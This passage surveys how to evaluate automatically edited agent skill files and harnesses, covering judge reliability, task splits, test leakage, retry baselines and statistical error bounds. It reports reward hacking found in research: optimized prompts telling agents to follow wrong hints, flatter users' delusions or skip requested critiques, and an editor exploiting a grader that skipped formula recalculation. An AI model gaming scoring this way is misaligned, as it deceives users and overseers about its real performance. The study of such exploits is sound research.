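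On SpreadsheetBench, which had the clearest overfitting, the judge ranked only 13 of 21 pairs correctly. Six of those were the pairs with GSO's guide, which it gave 92 points, while the other files got between 64 and 82. Of the other 15 pairs, seven were right, seven were wrong and one was a tie, so the judge did no better than chance at ranking the existing methods' files.

The value of a file depends on the tasks as well as the text, so a judge that gives each text a single rating will inevitably disagree with some results. On the clinical half of RBioBench, the file that a model wrote once and never edited beat Trace2Skill's file by one task, but on the other half it lost by one task.

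Predicting the effect of one edit was harder still. For 45 edits, the judge estimated the probability that the edit would repair a validation task and the probability that it would break one. Piao and colleagues combined the two into

$$u_J = p_J(\text{repair}) - 2\,p_J(\text{regression})$$

and compared the order of these values with the order of the actual changes in test score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated. The result was 0.39 for 21 edits on SpreadsheetBench and about zero for 24 edits on RBioBench. With only 21 edits, even 0.39 could be chance.

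These figures are low partly because of chance, which no reader can predict. A typical edit changes the result on a few test tasks at most, so chance has a large effect on the measured changes. Finished files differ by more, which makes them easier to rank. Someone with a folder of finished skills could use a judge to decide, with little effort, which to examine first. But the judge would be a poor acceptance gate. It called both the round 2 and round 9 edits harmful, so it would have rejected the helpful one.

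### Do edited prompts state the tricks they rely on?

An editor can also write down a way to exploit the verifier, such as the multiple-choice tip in the LiveMath file. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether a reader can find such exploits in prompts written by GEPA. They built three settings with deliberately flawed scoring. In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint at a wrong answer, and the agent gets the point for following it. In Targeted Sycophancy, the agent scores by agreeing with the delusions of users who trust AI. In Word Chain, the user asks the agent to criticize its own answer, but the agent scores better if it doesn't.

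The task model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three stronger models edited its prompts. Another model then read each prompt and judged whether it stated the exploit. Prompts that led to frequent exploitation usually stated the exploit as an explicit instruction. Two people labelled 120 examples, and they agreed with the judging models on 88% of labels and with each other on 93%.

The table shows how reliable the reader's warnings were. A prompt counts as exploitative if the agent took at least 40% of its chances to exploit the scoring, and as harmless if it took at most 20%.

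| Setting | Flagged prompts that were exploitative | Harmless prompts that the reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 85% | 30 of 56 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 78% | 2 of 47 |
| Word Chain | 87% | 2 of 39 |

Most of the 30 false alarms in Hinted MMLU were prompts that did tell the agent to follow the hint, but the agent didn't do so reliably.

The reader's task was easier in the study than it would be in practice, because Biddulph and Carroll asked the editor to look for exploits in three of the four versions of the experiment, and such an editor is more likely to describe what it found. With GEPA's ordinary instructions, only one Word Chain run led to frequent exploitation. For the prompts from that run, the reader recognized the exploit behind 32% of the exploitative answers, compared with 93% when the editor had been asked to look for exploits.

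The reader also knew which exploit to expect. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much this mattered by having a model delete the exploit from finished prompts. In Word Chain, the agent exploited the scoring 47% of the time before the deletions. The rate fell to 25% when the model had a description of the exploit, but only to 43% when it had a general definition of exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the description of the exploit. Anyone who audits a skill file should therefore have some typical user requests at hand.

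In rare cases a prompt encouraged an exploit without describing it. One included an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the agent began to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the agent as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and the agent then copied the script's answer more often. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such lines because they look odd or unnecessary.

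### Reading doesn't show which lines the agent uses

Much of an edited file may have no effect. Biddulph and Carroll had a model propose passages to delete from finished prompts and measured the score after each deletion. In every setting, prompts could lose more than half their length and keep at least 95% of their original score. A reader could not have been sure beforehand which passages affected the score. A copied detail may be in a passage that has no effect, in which case deleting it would not improve the agent.

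A reader also can't tell what the task model would do without the file, such as whether it could write the protein guide's lost program from memory. Finding out requires new runs with and without the file, on tasks the editor has not seen.

Even a clear and correct instruction can fail because of something outside the file. One group of Hinted MMLU prompts told the agent to repeat its earlier answer, which was rewarded in that setting. The agent often didn't, because the user's message told it not to anchor on its previous response. When Biddulph and Carroll removed that sentence from the user's message without changing the prompt, the average score rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

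## How should tasks be divided and methods compared so that the score is honest?

Running the agent again can reveal things that reading its instructions cannot, but only if the new tasks differ from the training tasks in relevant ways and competing methods get the same opportunities. A test score supports claims only about tasks that differ from the training tasks no more than the test tasks did. A gain from editing the instructions also means little if the same agent would have gained as much from a few extra attempts.

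### What each kind of split can show

Piao and colleagues divided their benchmarks in several ways, so their test scores support different claims:

| What is new in the test tasks | How they made the split | Claim that a test gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | SpreadsheetBench: tasks from separate official pools, with the same types of operation in both. RBioBench: different tasks, but the same R packages can recur | The file helps with more tasks like the training tasks |
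| Families of items | SciVisAgentBench: each of 84 families of data goes into one set only | The file helps with data unlike the training data |
| Repositories | SWE-bench Verified: four repositories for training and validation, two others for testing | The file helps with bugs in unfamiliar software |
| Specialties | HealthBench: different medical specialties in all three sets | The file helps with questions from other branches of medicine |

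Zhang and colleagues developed HarnessCompass on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks and tested it on the other 450. Because the tasks were chosen at random, bugs from the same repositories almost certainly appear in both sets. A gain on the 450 tasks would therefore show that the harness helps with other bugs in familiar software.

How the validation tasks differ from the training tasks also matters. On SWE-bench, Piao and colleagues drew both from the same four repositories, so a rule that suits only those repositories can pass the acceptance gate. On HealthBench, the validation tasks cover different specialties from the training tasks, so a rule that is too narrow may fail before the file is final.

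None of these splits shows that a file works outside its benchmark. Showing that requires testing the file on a second benchmark without further edits. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026), which edits harnesses for tasks with images, sound and video, reports results on the tasks used for editing, unseen tasks from the same dataset, and datasets from other sources. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each training batch from five benchmarks and tests on five more that were not used in the first stage of editing.

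Testing on a separate set of documents can change the ranking of methods. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared edited harnesses on OfficeQA, whose questions are about US Treasury documents. On 76 held-out questions, the existing method HarnessEvolve scored highest, with 69.3% against 68.0% for the unedited harness. On 90 questions about a separate set of documents, it scored lowest of the five systems, with 24.1% against 27.0% for the unedited harness. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the first result alone would have given no reason to doubt the method.

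Training and test tasks can also have too little in common. If they share nothing, a poor test score doesn't show whether the editor failed to draw the right lesson or never had the chance to learn it. Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for "capability overlap without solution overlap" in *EngramBench*. Their benchmark has 30 software projects for learning and 13 for testing, and the two sets share no business logic. They trace requirements in the test projects back to events in the learning projects. For example, one test project must preserve messages and their identity when delivery fails. In a learning project on a different subject, the agent had already dealt with a server error by sending the same message again.

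Tan and colleagues argue that tasks from one repository make a poor test of learning, because an agent can copy local code from an earlier fix. But such copying is useful to someone who will only work in that repository, so for that user it is appropriate to train on some of the repository's tasks and test on others.

Related tasks need to stay in the same set, however the tasks are divided. In SpreadsheetBench v2, ten debugging tasks can share one reference workbook. A random split would put some of them in the training set and others in the test set, which would give the editor the test answers. Huang and colleagues kept tasks with a common workbook, family of formulas or template folder together.

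The four skills that EvoSkill v2 finally produced show the effect of that choice. Two of them cover only the three template folders in the training set, and no validation or test task comes from those folders. Several descriptions list training file names, such as `06_DigiMark`, although the editor's instructions included a warning that skills describing particular training tasks would not transfer. If the test set had included tasks from the same folders, these skills could have raised the test score.

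### How test information reaches the editor

Even a good split fails if the editor can see across it. The main paths are these:

| Path | How information gets through | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | The editor can open the benchmark's whole data folder | Fix the split before the first edit and give the editor a copy of the training tasks only |
| File names | A folder listing shows the names and number of the test files | Leave test files off the editor's machine, including empty folders and indexes |
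| Reference answers | The answers sit beside the tasks, or a training task has the same answer as a test task | Store test answers with the verifier and keep tasks with a common answer in one set |
| Grader code | The code contains expected outputs, tolerances or exploitable defects | Run the grader elsewhere and return only the results for training tasks |
| Earlier scores | A person or program sees test scores, then chooses another version or setting | Choose everything first and run the test tasks last |
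| Shared skill folder | The agent or editor saves notes during one test task, and the agent reads them during the next | Start every attempt from a clean workspace with a read-only copy of the final file |

Information about the test questions can also leak through the internet. Huang and colleagues let their agents reach only the service that runs the model, and Piao and colleagues cut off the network for RBioBench. An agent's memory of earlier work can leak information too, just as a shared folder can.

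The editor in EvoSkill v2 is a coding agent that can open any file within its reach, so Huang and colleagues control what is on its machine instead of relying on instructions. Before the first edit, another agent, the benchmark adaptor, reads the user's description, the data, the split and the grader. It writes a fixed list that assigns every task to a set, and fills a reference folder for the editor. The folder, which Huang and colleagues checked by hand, leaves out the grader and everything about validation and test tasks.

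The adaptor and the editor have to be separate agents. An agent that did both jobs could raise the score by moving difficult tasks out of the test set.

After each round, the program that runs the loop sends the editor only the training rollouts, their scores, the files the agent left behind and the skills it used. The editor can write only to a folder for the next set of skills and a folder for private notes. In one setting, it can also read the answers to the training tasks, which does not count as leakage.

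Isolation doesn't help if the grader is wrong. In an earlier version of the system, the SpreadsheetBench v2 grader compared the values stored with the formulas without recalculating them. The editor exploited this flaw by writing a skill that told the agent to repair formula text but never recalculate the workbook. Such a skill raises both training and test scores. Huang and colleagues now recalculate every workbook before comparing it and leave the choice of grader to the user.

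### Does editing beat simply trying again?

An editing loop runs the agent many times. Some of its apparent gain may come from those extra attempts, so a fair comparison gives an agent with a fixed harness the same number of attempts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison. They are a different group from the one behind SkillGrad. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method could make five attempts at each task:

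- In parallel sampling, the agent makes five separate attempts and returns one.
- In sequential refinement, the agent reads a summary of its last attempt before it tries again.
- In harness evolution, a second agent edits one harness for all the tasks after each round. Wang and colleagues used a method called Agentic Harness Engineering for this, and switched off the part that looks for ready-made harnesses for the benchmark.
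- In harness scaling, the second agent edits a separate harness for each task.

They ran everything twice, once without the benchmark's unit tests and once with them. The unit tests are small programs that check whether the agent has solved a task. Without them, the agent judges its own parallel attempts and picks the best. The table gives averages over the three models:

| Method | Without unit tests: answer returned | With unit tests: main score | With unit tests: solved at least once in five attempts |
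|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution does worst of the four methods in every column, but the most striking gap, 69.7% against 82.0% for parallel sampling, exaggerates the difference. The 69.7% is a success rate for single attempts. Parallel sampling uses the unit tests to pick a successful attempt whenever there is one among the five, so its 82.0% is a best-of-five score. Harness evolution's best-of-five score is 79.0%. Most of the remaining three-point gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution had the higher best-of-five score, 89.3% to 87.1%.

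The comparison also gives parallel sampling a program that can tell which of five answers is right, which users seldom have for a new task. Harness evolution is supposed to help in that situation, because it produces a harness that anyone can reuse. The most relevant result is therefore the one on new tasks.

For that test, Wang and colleagues divided the 89 tasks into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. On the test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. The average score stayed at 63.2% after editing. After twice as many rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.0%, compared with 63.3% with the original harness.

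Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence that editing didn't help. Even on the tasks used for editing, harness evolution had raised the single-attempt success rate by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. They give no training scores for the divided tasks, so nobody can calculate retention. They also suggest another explanation, that Terminal-Bench depends little on the harness because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that a model can solve at all.

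The edits do copy details from individual tasks, most clearly in harness scaling. For a task about counting tokens in a dataset, the editor wrote facts about that dataset's columns into the prompt. For a task about building a compiler, it recorded which version of another program to install. Wang and colleagues conclude that most edits "memorize fixes". A capable agent could find much of this information in a single attempt, so including it in the prompt saves time but seldom makes a hard task solvable.

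### When fitting the task is the aim

The same study found large benefits from editing in long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games with unstated rules and scores an agent by how few actions it needs compared with people. Wang and colleagues gave each agent up to 2,000 actions per game on the 25 public games. With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1. When the agents could write their own notes, skills and tools during the game, the scores rose to 77.5 and 38.2.

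For example, in one game GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols on the screen. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote a program to compare the symbols and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

The gains were smaller on five longer strategy and adventure games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where each agent had 12 hours per game. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7, and GPT-5.4's rose from 45.9 to 49.8.

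These scores come from the same games that the agents were adapting to, which is acceptable here because the aim is to do well in this game, the game supplies feedback throughout, and nobody has to use the tools elsewhere. A program that recognizes one game's symbols is appropriate in a file that the agent discards after the game, though it would be overfitting in a general skill file. The results don't show that the tools would help in another game.

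### Equal feedback and equal retries

Methods should be compared with equal feedback as well as equal attempts. In Huang and colleagues' main spreadsheet experiment, EvoSkill v2's editor could open the expected workbooks, while SkillOpt's editor saw only a list of wrong cells with their correct values. EvoSkill v2 passed 126 of 312 test attempts and SkillOpt passed 102. When both editors learned only whether each attempt had passed, EvoSkill v2 passed 105 and SkillOpt passed 107. Most of EvoSkill v2's lead on this benchmark therefore seems to come from the richer feedback, or from that feedback combined with an editor able to use it.

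In the second comparison, EvoSkill v2's editor cost \$0.53 and SkillOpt's cost \$6.65. But these figures leave out the cost of the task model's attempts, and EvoSkill v2 makes three attempts at each training task per round, while SkillOpt makes one.

Retries during the test also matter. Piao and colleagues' method writes a new skill for each test task and is allowed to repair its output once, but the methods they compare it with are not allowed a repair. They acknowledge that they are comparing whole methods, so the results don't show how much of the lead would remain if every agent had a second try.

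### Run the agent with and without the file

The simplest check of a finished file is to run the same tasks with and without it. *SelfEvoSkill* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs, with the same starting files and settings, to find which passages of a skill do harm. If an agent pushes code straight to a project's main branch in both runs, the skill is probably not the cause, but if it does so only with the skill, the instruction about pushing is worth checking.

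In one of their cases, the agent had to draw an interactive chart from data. It passed all 13 checks without the skill but only 12 with it, because it got an exact column label wrong. Someone who saw only the run with the skill might have blamed the agent and added another rule.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether including a run without the skill helps. They revised skills for 89 tasks, first using pairs of runs with and without the skill, then using pairs in which both runs had it. The average score was 64.0% with the first kind of pair and 59.4% with the second. The difference amounts to about four tasks, so it is at most suggestive evidence that the run without the skill helps.

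Their main result, 73.9% with revised skills against 40.9% with none, doesn't show whether the skills are useful in general, because each skill was scored on the one task it had been revised for. They reported the better of two results for every method, but each revised skill had followed up to ten practice runs on its task, and the agent without a skill had no practice runs.

A test that supplies the right skill file doesn't measure whether the agent can choose that file itself, which users depend on it to do. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) therefore plans three conditions: no skill, a skill chosen for the task, and a library from which the agent must choose. It repeats all three with the agent's memory on and off.

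### Change the names, numbers and layout

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can't reveal overfitting to a pattern that appears throughout it. In the OfficeQA documents, 95% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", come immediately before a table. An agent that looks for units only in the line before a table will do well on both training and held-out tasks, but badly on documents that state units elsewhere.

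Zhu and colleagues look for such habits by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks while the questions, answers and evidence stay the same. Programs check that a change preserves the task. They then run the original and the edited harness on both versions. For a skill file $s$, the loss of gain is

$$L(s) = G_{\text{original}}(s) - G_{\text{altered}}(s)$$

where each $G$ is the gain over the agent with no file. The agent without the file has to attempt the altered tasks too, because the change may make them harder for everyone.

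On 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software repairs, HarnessEvolve gained 8.57 points over the original harness. The gain was 3.81 points after a change to the format of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output. With five attempts per task, these gains amount to nine and four extra successes out of 105 attempts, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

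The evidence is stronger on Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks into which Zhu and colleagues deliberately built shortcuts. When they removed the shortcuts, HarnessEvolve's gain on 208 held-out tasks fell from 11.70 to 3.04 points, a drop of 8.66 points (95% interval 2.4 to 14.9).

An instruction that looks general can also depend on how the search results are formatted. One edited OfficeQA harness told the agent to "keep an explicit unit for every operand", which is sound advice for any calculation. The harness gained 8.2 points on the original questions, but it scored 5.1 points below the unedited harness when the search results were in another format. The agent had apparently relied on finding units in their usual place. The editor had already used these questions, so the size of the drop is only a rough estimate.

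For example, suppose again that the editor has replaced the placeholders in the invented table-joining skill's command with the column name `customer_id` and the file name `summary.csv`, but that the test tasks now use these names too.

To alter the 20 test tasks, a developer renames the column to `client_no` in every table and asks for `totals.csv`. The developer also changes the numbers, runs the reference solution again to get the new expected tables, and confirms that the verifier accepts them. The agent then attempts both versions with three different files:

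| | Original test tasks passed | Altered test tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Edited file | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Edited file with the placeholders restored | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

With the edited file, the agent passes seven more of the original test tasks than it does with no file, a gain of 35 points. On the altered tasks it passes four fewer, a loss of 20 points, because the fixed command misleads it. The difference is $L = 35 - (-20) = 55$ points. The original test tasks did not reveal this problem because they shared the two names with the training tasks. With no file, the agent passes 12 tasks in each version, which suggests that the alteration did not make the tasks harder.

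A similar test would suit one of EvoSkill v2's skills. According to its description, the agent should open the skill when a file name or request mentions a type of error, such as double counting. Benchmark files may have such names, but few people name a workbook after the mistakes in it. Giving the files neutral names would show whether the agent still finds and uses the skill.

### Remove the suspect lines

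The last row of the invented table also tests particular lines, showing that the two names caused the failures and that the file is worth keeping without them. A developer can test a real file the same way, by deleting or generalizing each suspect line and repeating the same tasks. If the score on new tasks doesn't change, the line was probably unnecessary.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026). Their agents learned only from failed attempts and never saw the verifier's judgements. Many of the resulting lessons were wrong or too broad. For example, one agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". Zhao and colleagues checked the lessons by hand and picked out the correct ones. They then ran the agents with all the lessons, only the correct ones,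 or none, both on the tasks that had produced the lessons and on new tasks.

Removing the faulty lessons helped modestly on the old tasks in all five combinations of model, method and benchmark. In four of the five, however, agents with only correct lessons still did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. The remaining lessons were true but tied to the steps and conditions of the original tasks. A file can therefore pass a check for errors and still not help on new tasks.

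### The figures a report should contain

A reader can judge an edited skill file from these figures:

- The number of training, validation and test tasks, what is new in the test tasks, and which related tasks the developers kept together.
- The success rates with and without the file on both training and test tasks, which give the two gains and the retention, with the uncertainty of each.
- The number of repairs and regressions on the test tasks. A file that repairs six tasks and breaks six has no net gain, but some users will find that it ruins work the agent used to do well.
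- The number of attempts per task, and whether a score describes a single attempt or the best of several. Crashed attempts should count as failures, as they do for Piao and colleagues and for Wang and colleagues.
- The attempts and money spent on editing, and the score of an agent that spends the same budget on repeated attempts with the same feedback.
- A list of what the editor could read, including answers, scores and anything on the internet.
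- The gain on altered tasks, with a description of each change.
- The time or tokens per attempt. Tan and colleagues found that skills cut coding time by more than 55% even though exact implementation remained a bottleneck, a benefit that success rates alone would miss.

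## How far can a score be trusted when tasks are few and reused?

Forty test tasks are too few to estimate a skill file's pass rate to within ten points. The validation score is even less reliable, because the editing loop uses the same tasks every round and keeps the edits that scored well on them.

### The error of a single score

If an agent passes 30% of 40 test tasks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{40}} \approx 0.072$$

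or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 16% to 44%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool, and the interval describes the pass rate on that pool.

The formula treats every task as independent evidence, but related tasks carry less information. On a reading test whose questions share passages, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the formula gives. In an extreme case, 40 tasks might come from four workbooks, with all ten tasks from each workbook passing or failing together. The developer then has only four independent observations, and the standard error is 23 points.

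Evaluations can easily miss other sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 7 points should be about 12 to 18 points.

### Pair the tasks and repeat the runs

With SkillOpt's final file for SpreadsheetBench, the agent passed 16 of 40 test tasks in Piao and colleagues' comparison, up from 11 without a file. How convincing those five extra tasks are depends on how many tasks changed. If the file repairs a share $r$ of the $n$ tasks and breaks a share $b$, the standard error of the gain is

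$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{r + b - (r-b)^2}{n}}$$

The last two rows of this table show two hypothetical ways to gain five tasks:

| | Standard error | Gain of 12.5 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two pass rates only | 10.5 points | 1.2 |
| 5 repairs, no regressions | 5.2 points | 2.4 |
| 9 repairs, 4 regressions | 8.8 points | 1.4 |

With so few changes, a coin-toss calculation is safer. If the file had no effect, each changed task would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression. Five changes would then all go the same way one time in 16, so even the middle row is borderline.

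*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models task by task. (This Wang did not write SkillGrad or the Terminal-Bench comparison.) With one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single score. For 40 tasks and a 30% pass rate, that is 7 points, compared with 10 for an unpaired comparison, so a gain has to reach about six tasks, or two standard errors, before it is convincing. Two versions of one agent may be more alike than two models, which would make the error smaller.

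Running each task several times reduces another part of the error. Miller splits the variance of a score into the part that comes from the choice of tasks and the part that comes from the model's randomness. With $K$ runs of each task,

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

Miller's example assumes that the agent's chance of passing a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $V_{\text{tasks}} = 1/12$ and $V_{\text{runs}} = 1/6$. On 40 tasks, the standard error is then 7.9 points with one run per task and 5.6 points with four. More runs per task cannot reduce it below 4.6 points.

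Repeats and pairing work best together, because pairing cancels much of the variation in task difficulty. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 tasks, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is 11 points with neither, 8 with either alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

Developers should report other sources of error besides the variation between runs. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals because they reflect only that variation and omit the error from sampling fewer than 100 tasks.

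Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem of noisy scores. Piao and colleagues ran their model at temperature zero, where it picks the most likely next token, but Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. In a simple case, a question the model would answer correctly 60% of the time becomes a certain pass, and one at 40% becomes a certain failure. In Miller's example, a single run then has the same standard error as before, but repeating the run no longer reduces that error.

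### The best of many edits looks good by luck

Suppose an editor proposes 20 edits, none of which changes the agent's true pass rate of 40%, and the gate scores each edit on 20 validation tasks. Each score has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring edit will look about 20 points better than it is, passing about 12 tasks instead of the expected 8.

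The same calculation for other numbers of edits and tasks gives the average luck of the winner:

| Useless edits tried | 20 validation tasks | 40 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 points | 9 points | 4 points |
| 20 | 20 points | 14 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 27 points | 19 points | 9 points |

Ten times as many tasks cut the luck by about two-thirds, while five times as many edits add only about a third.

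These figures assume independent scores. In practice, every edit is tested on the same tasks, so an easy set raises all the scores without favouring any one edit. If two-thirds of the variance comes from the model's randomness, as in Miller's example, the best of 20 edits on 20 tasks still scores about 17 points above its true average on those tasks.

Accepting an edit because of a lucky score also makes it harder for later edits to be accepted. If the gate then requires a score above 12 of 20, an edit that raises the true pass rate from 40% to 50% has only a 13% chance of acceptance. This example illustrates Huang and colleagues' objection to gates with noisy scores.

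A common precaution is to rank versions by a cautious estimate instead of the average. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) subtracts half a standard error from each version's average score. This penalizes versions with erratic results or few trials. When all versions have similar standard errors, it lowers every score by about the same amount, so it does little to prevent the selection of a version that scored well by luck. On one group of puzzle games, the best score during editing was 0.56, and the selected version scored 0.36 on unseen games. The scores rose in steps of one ninth, so the editing set probably had only nine tasks. The original harness scored zero, so the edits were still useful.

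### Why a gate stops being an unseen test

An editor that never sees the validation tasks can still fit its file to them, because every accept-or-reject decision carries some information about them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for any held-out data that analysts use repeatedly. The usual guarantees require that a candidate not depend on the held-out data, but after the first decision, the next candidate does depend on it.

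Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They generated 20,000 rows of 10,000 random numbers, gave each row a random yes-or-no label, and used half the rows for training and half as a holdout. A simulated analyst kept the columns that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then predicted each label by a majority vote of 500 of them. The reported accuracy was over 63% on both halves, although no method can do better than 50% on new rows.

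One of their arguments relies on counting the possible sequences of decisions. Twenty accept-or-reject decisions have $2^{20}$ possible sequences, about a million, and the editor could end up with a different file after each. The result is as uncertain as if the developer had picked the file from a million candidates by their validation scores. If the gate accepts at most three of the 20 edits, only 1,351 sequences are possible. A gate that seldom accepts therefore reveals less, provided the editor learns only the decisions and not the scores.

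### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout data. For each candidate, it works as follows:

1. It compares the candidate's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, blurred by random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that this score is about right.
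3. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout on the random data, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy. On data where some columns did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

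Thresholdout suits large datasets. In a validation set of 20, each task is worth five points, so a four-point difference is less than one task. Dwork and colleagues' theorem would require over a million holdout tasks to guarantee 20 answers to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. But they say the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and 10,000 rows were enough in their experiment.

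The Ladder is closer to an acceptance gate. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed it for machine learning competitions, in which teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations. For $k$ submissions scored on $n$ examples, the error is at most of the order

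$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

while a leaderboard that reports every score can be wrong by the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with $k$.

Blum and Hardt tested this with an attack that submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The combined entry scored much better than chance on an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, but no better than chance on 8,000 other labels. The same attack biased the Ladder's scores only slightly. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, but little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

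A second version of the Ladder needs no preset margin. A new entry has to beat the best one by more than one paired standard error. Here is how that rule would treat three possible edits on 20 validation tasks:

| Edit | Gain | Paired standard error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 repair, no regressions | 5 points | 5.0 points | Reject |
| 2 repairs, no regressions | 10 points | 6.9 points | Accept |
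| 4 repairs, 2 regressions | 10 points | 12.4 points | Reject |

SkillOpt's gate requires only a higher score, so it would accept all three. Requiring a gain of one standard error is still lenient, since a useless edit would pass about one time in six. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, and with 20 tasks their formula gives no useful guarantee. The rule does at least stop the loop from accepting edits that gain only a single task.

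Restarting the editing loop weakens the Ladder's protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant uses. A developer who runs the loop ten times on the same validation tasks and keeps the best result is in a similar position to a participant with ten accounts.

### A bound based on the length of the text

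Another approach ignores the history of edits and asks how many different texts the editor could have written. Let $\hat a(s)$ be the share of $n$ training tasks that the agent passes with file $s$, and $a(s)$ its true pass rate on the pool the tasks came from. For one file that somebody fixed before seeing the tasks, Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$\Pr[\hat a(s) - a(s) \geq \varepsilon] \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

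Now give every possible file a probability $P(s)$ in advance, with a total of at most 1. A language model can supply these numbers, because it assigns a probability to any text. Choose a separate $\varepsilon$ for each file so that its chance of failure, the right-hand side, equals $\delta P(s)$. Added up over all files, the chance of any failure is then at most $\delta$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every file satisfies

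$$\hat a(s) - a(s) \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(s)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound holds for all files at once, so it stays valid however the editor searches and however many rounds it runs. A longer or more unusual file has a lower $P(s)$, which weakens the guarantee.

As an illustration, suppose the language model gives each token a probability of about one in seven, which adds 2 to $\ln(1/P)$ per token. With 95% confidence, the largest possible gaps are:

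| | 40 training tasks | 1,000 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token prompt | 73 points | 15 points |
| 300-token skill file | 275 points | 55 points |

The guarantee is useful for the short prompt with 1,000 tasks. It is useless for the skill file with 40 tasks, because the limit it gives is above 100 points and no gap can be that large. A 300-token file would need about 30,000 training tasks to limit the gap to 10 points.

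Random identifiers loosen this bound considerably. A 36-character task identifier like the one in the protein file has 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens. If the digits are random, it adds $32 \ln 16 \approx 89$ to $\ln(1/P)$, as much as 44 ordinary tokens. Adding one such identifier to the 20-token prompt would raise its bound on 1,000 tasks from 15 points to 26. Copied words such as `summary.csv` add far less, because a language model assigns them high probability, so $\ln(1/P)$ is a poor detector of copying in general.

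The bound also assumes that the training tasks are independent draws from the pool the user cares about, and that the choice of $P$ doesn't depend on those tasks. A language model whose pretraining data included the benchmark could violate the second assumption, since it might assign a fairly high probability to an identifier copied from it.

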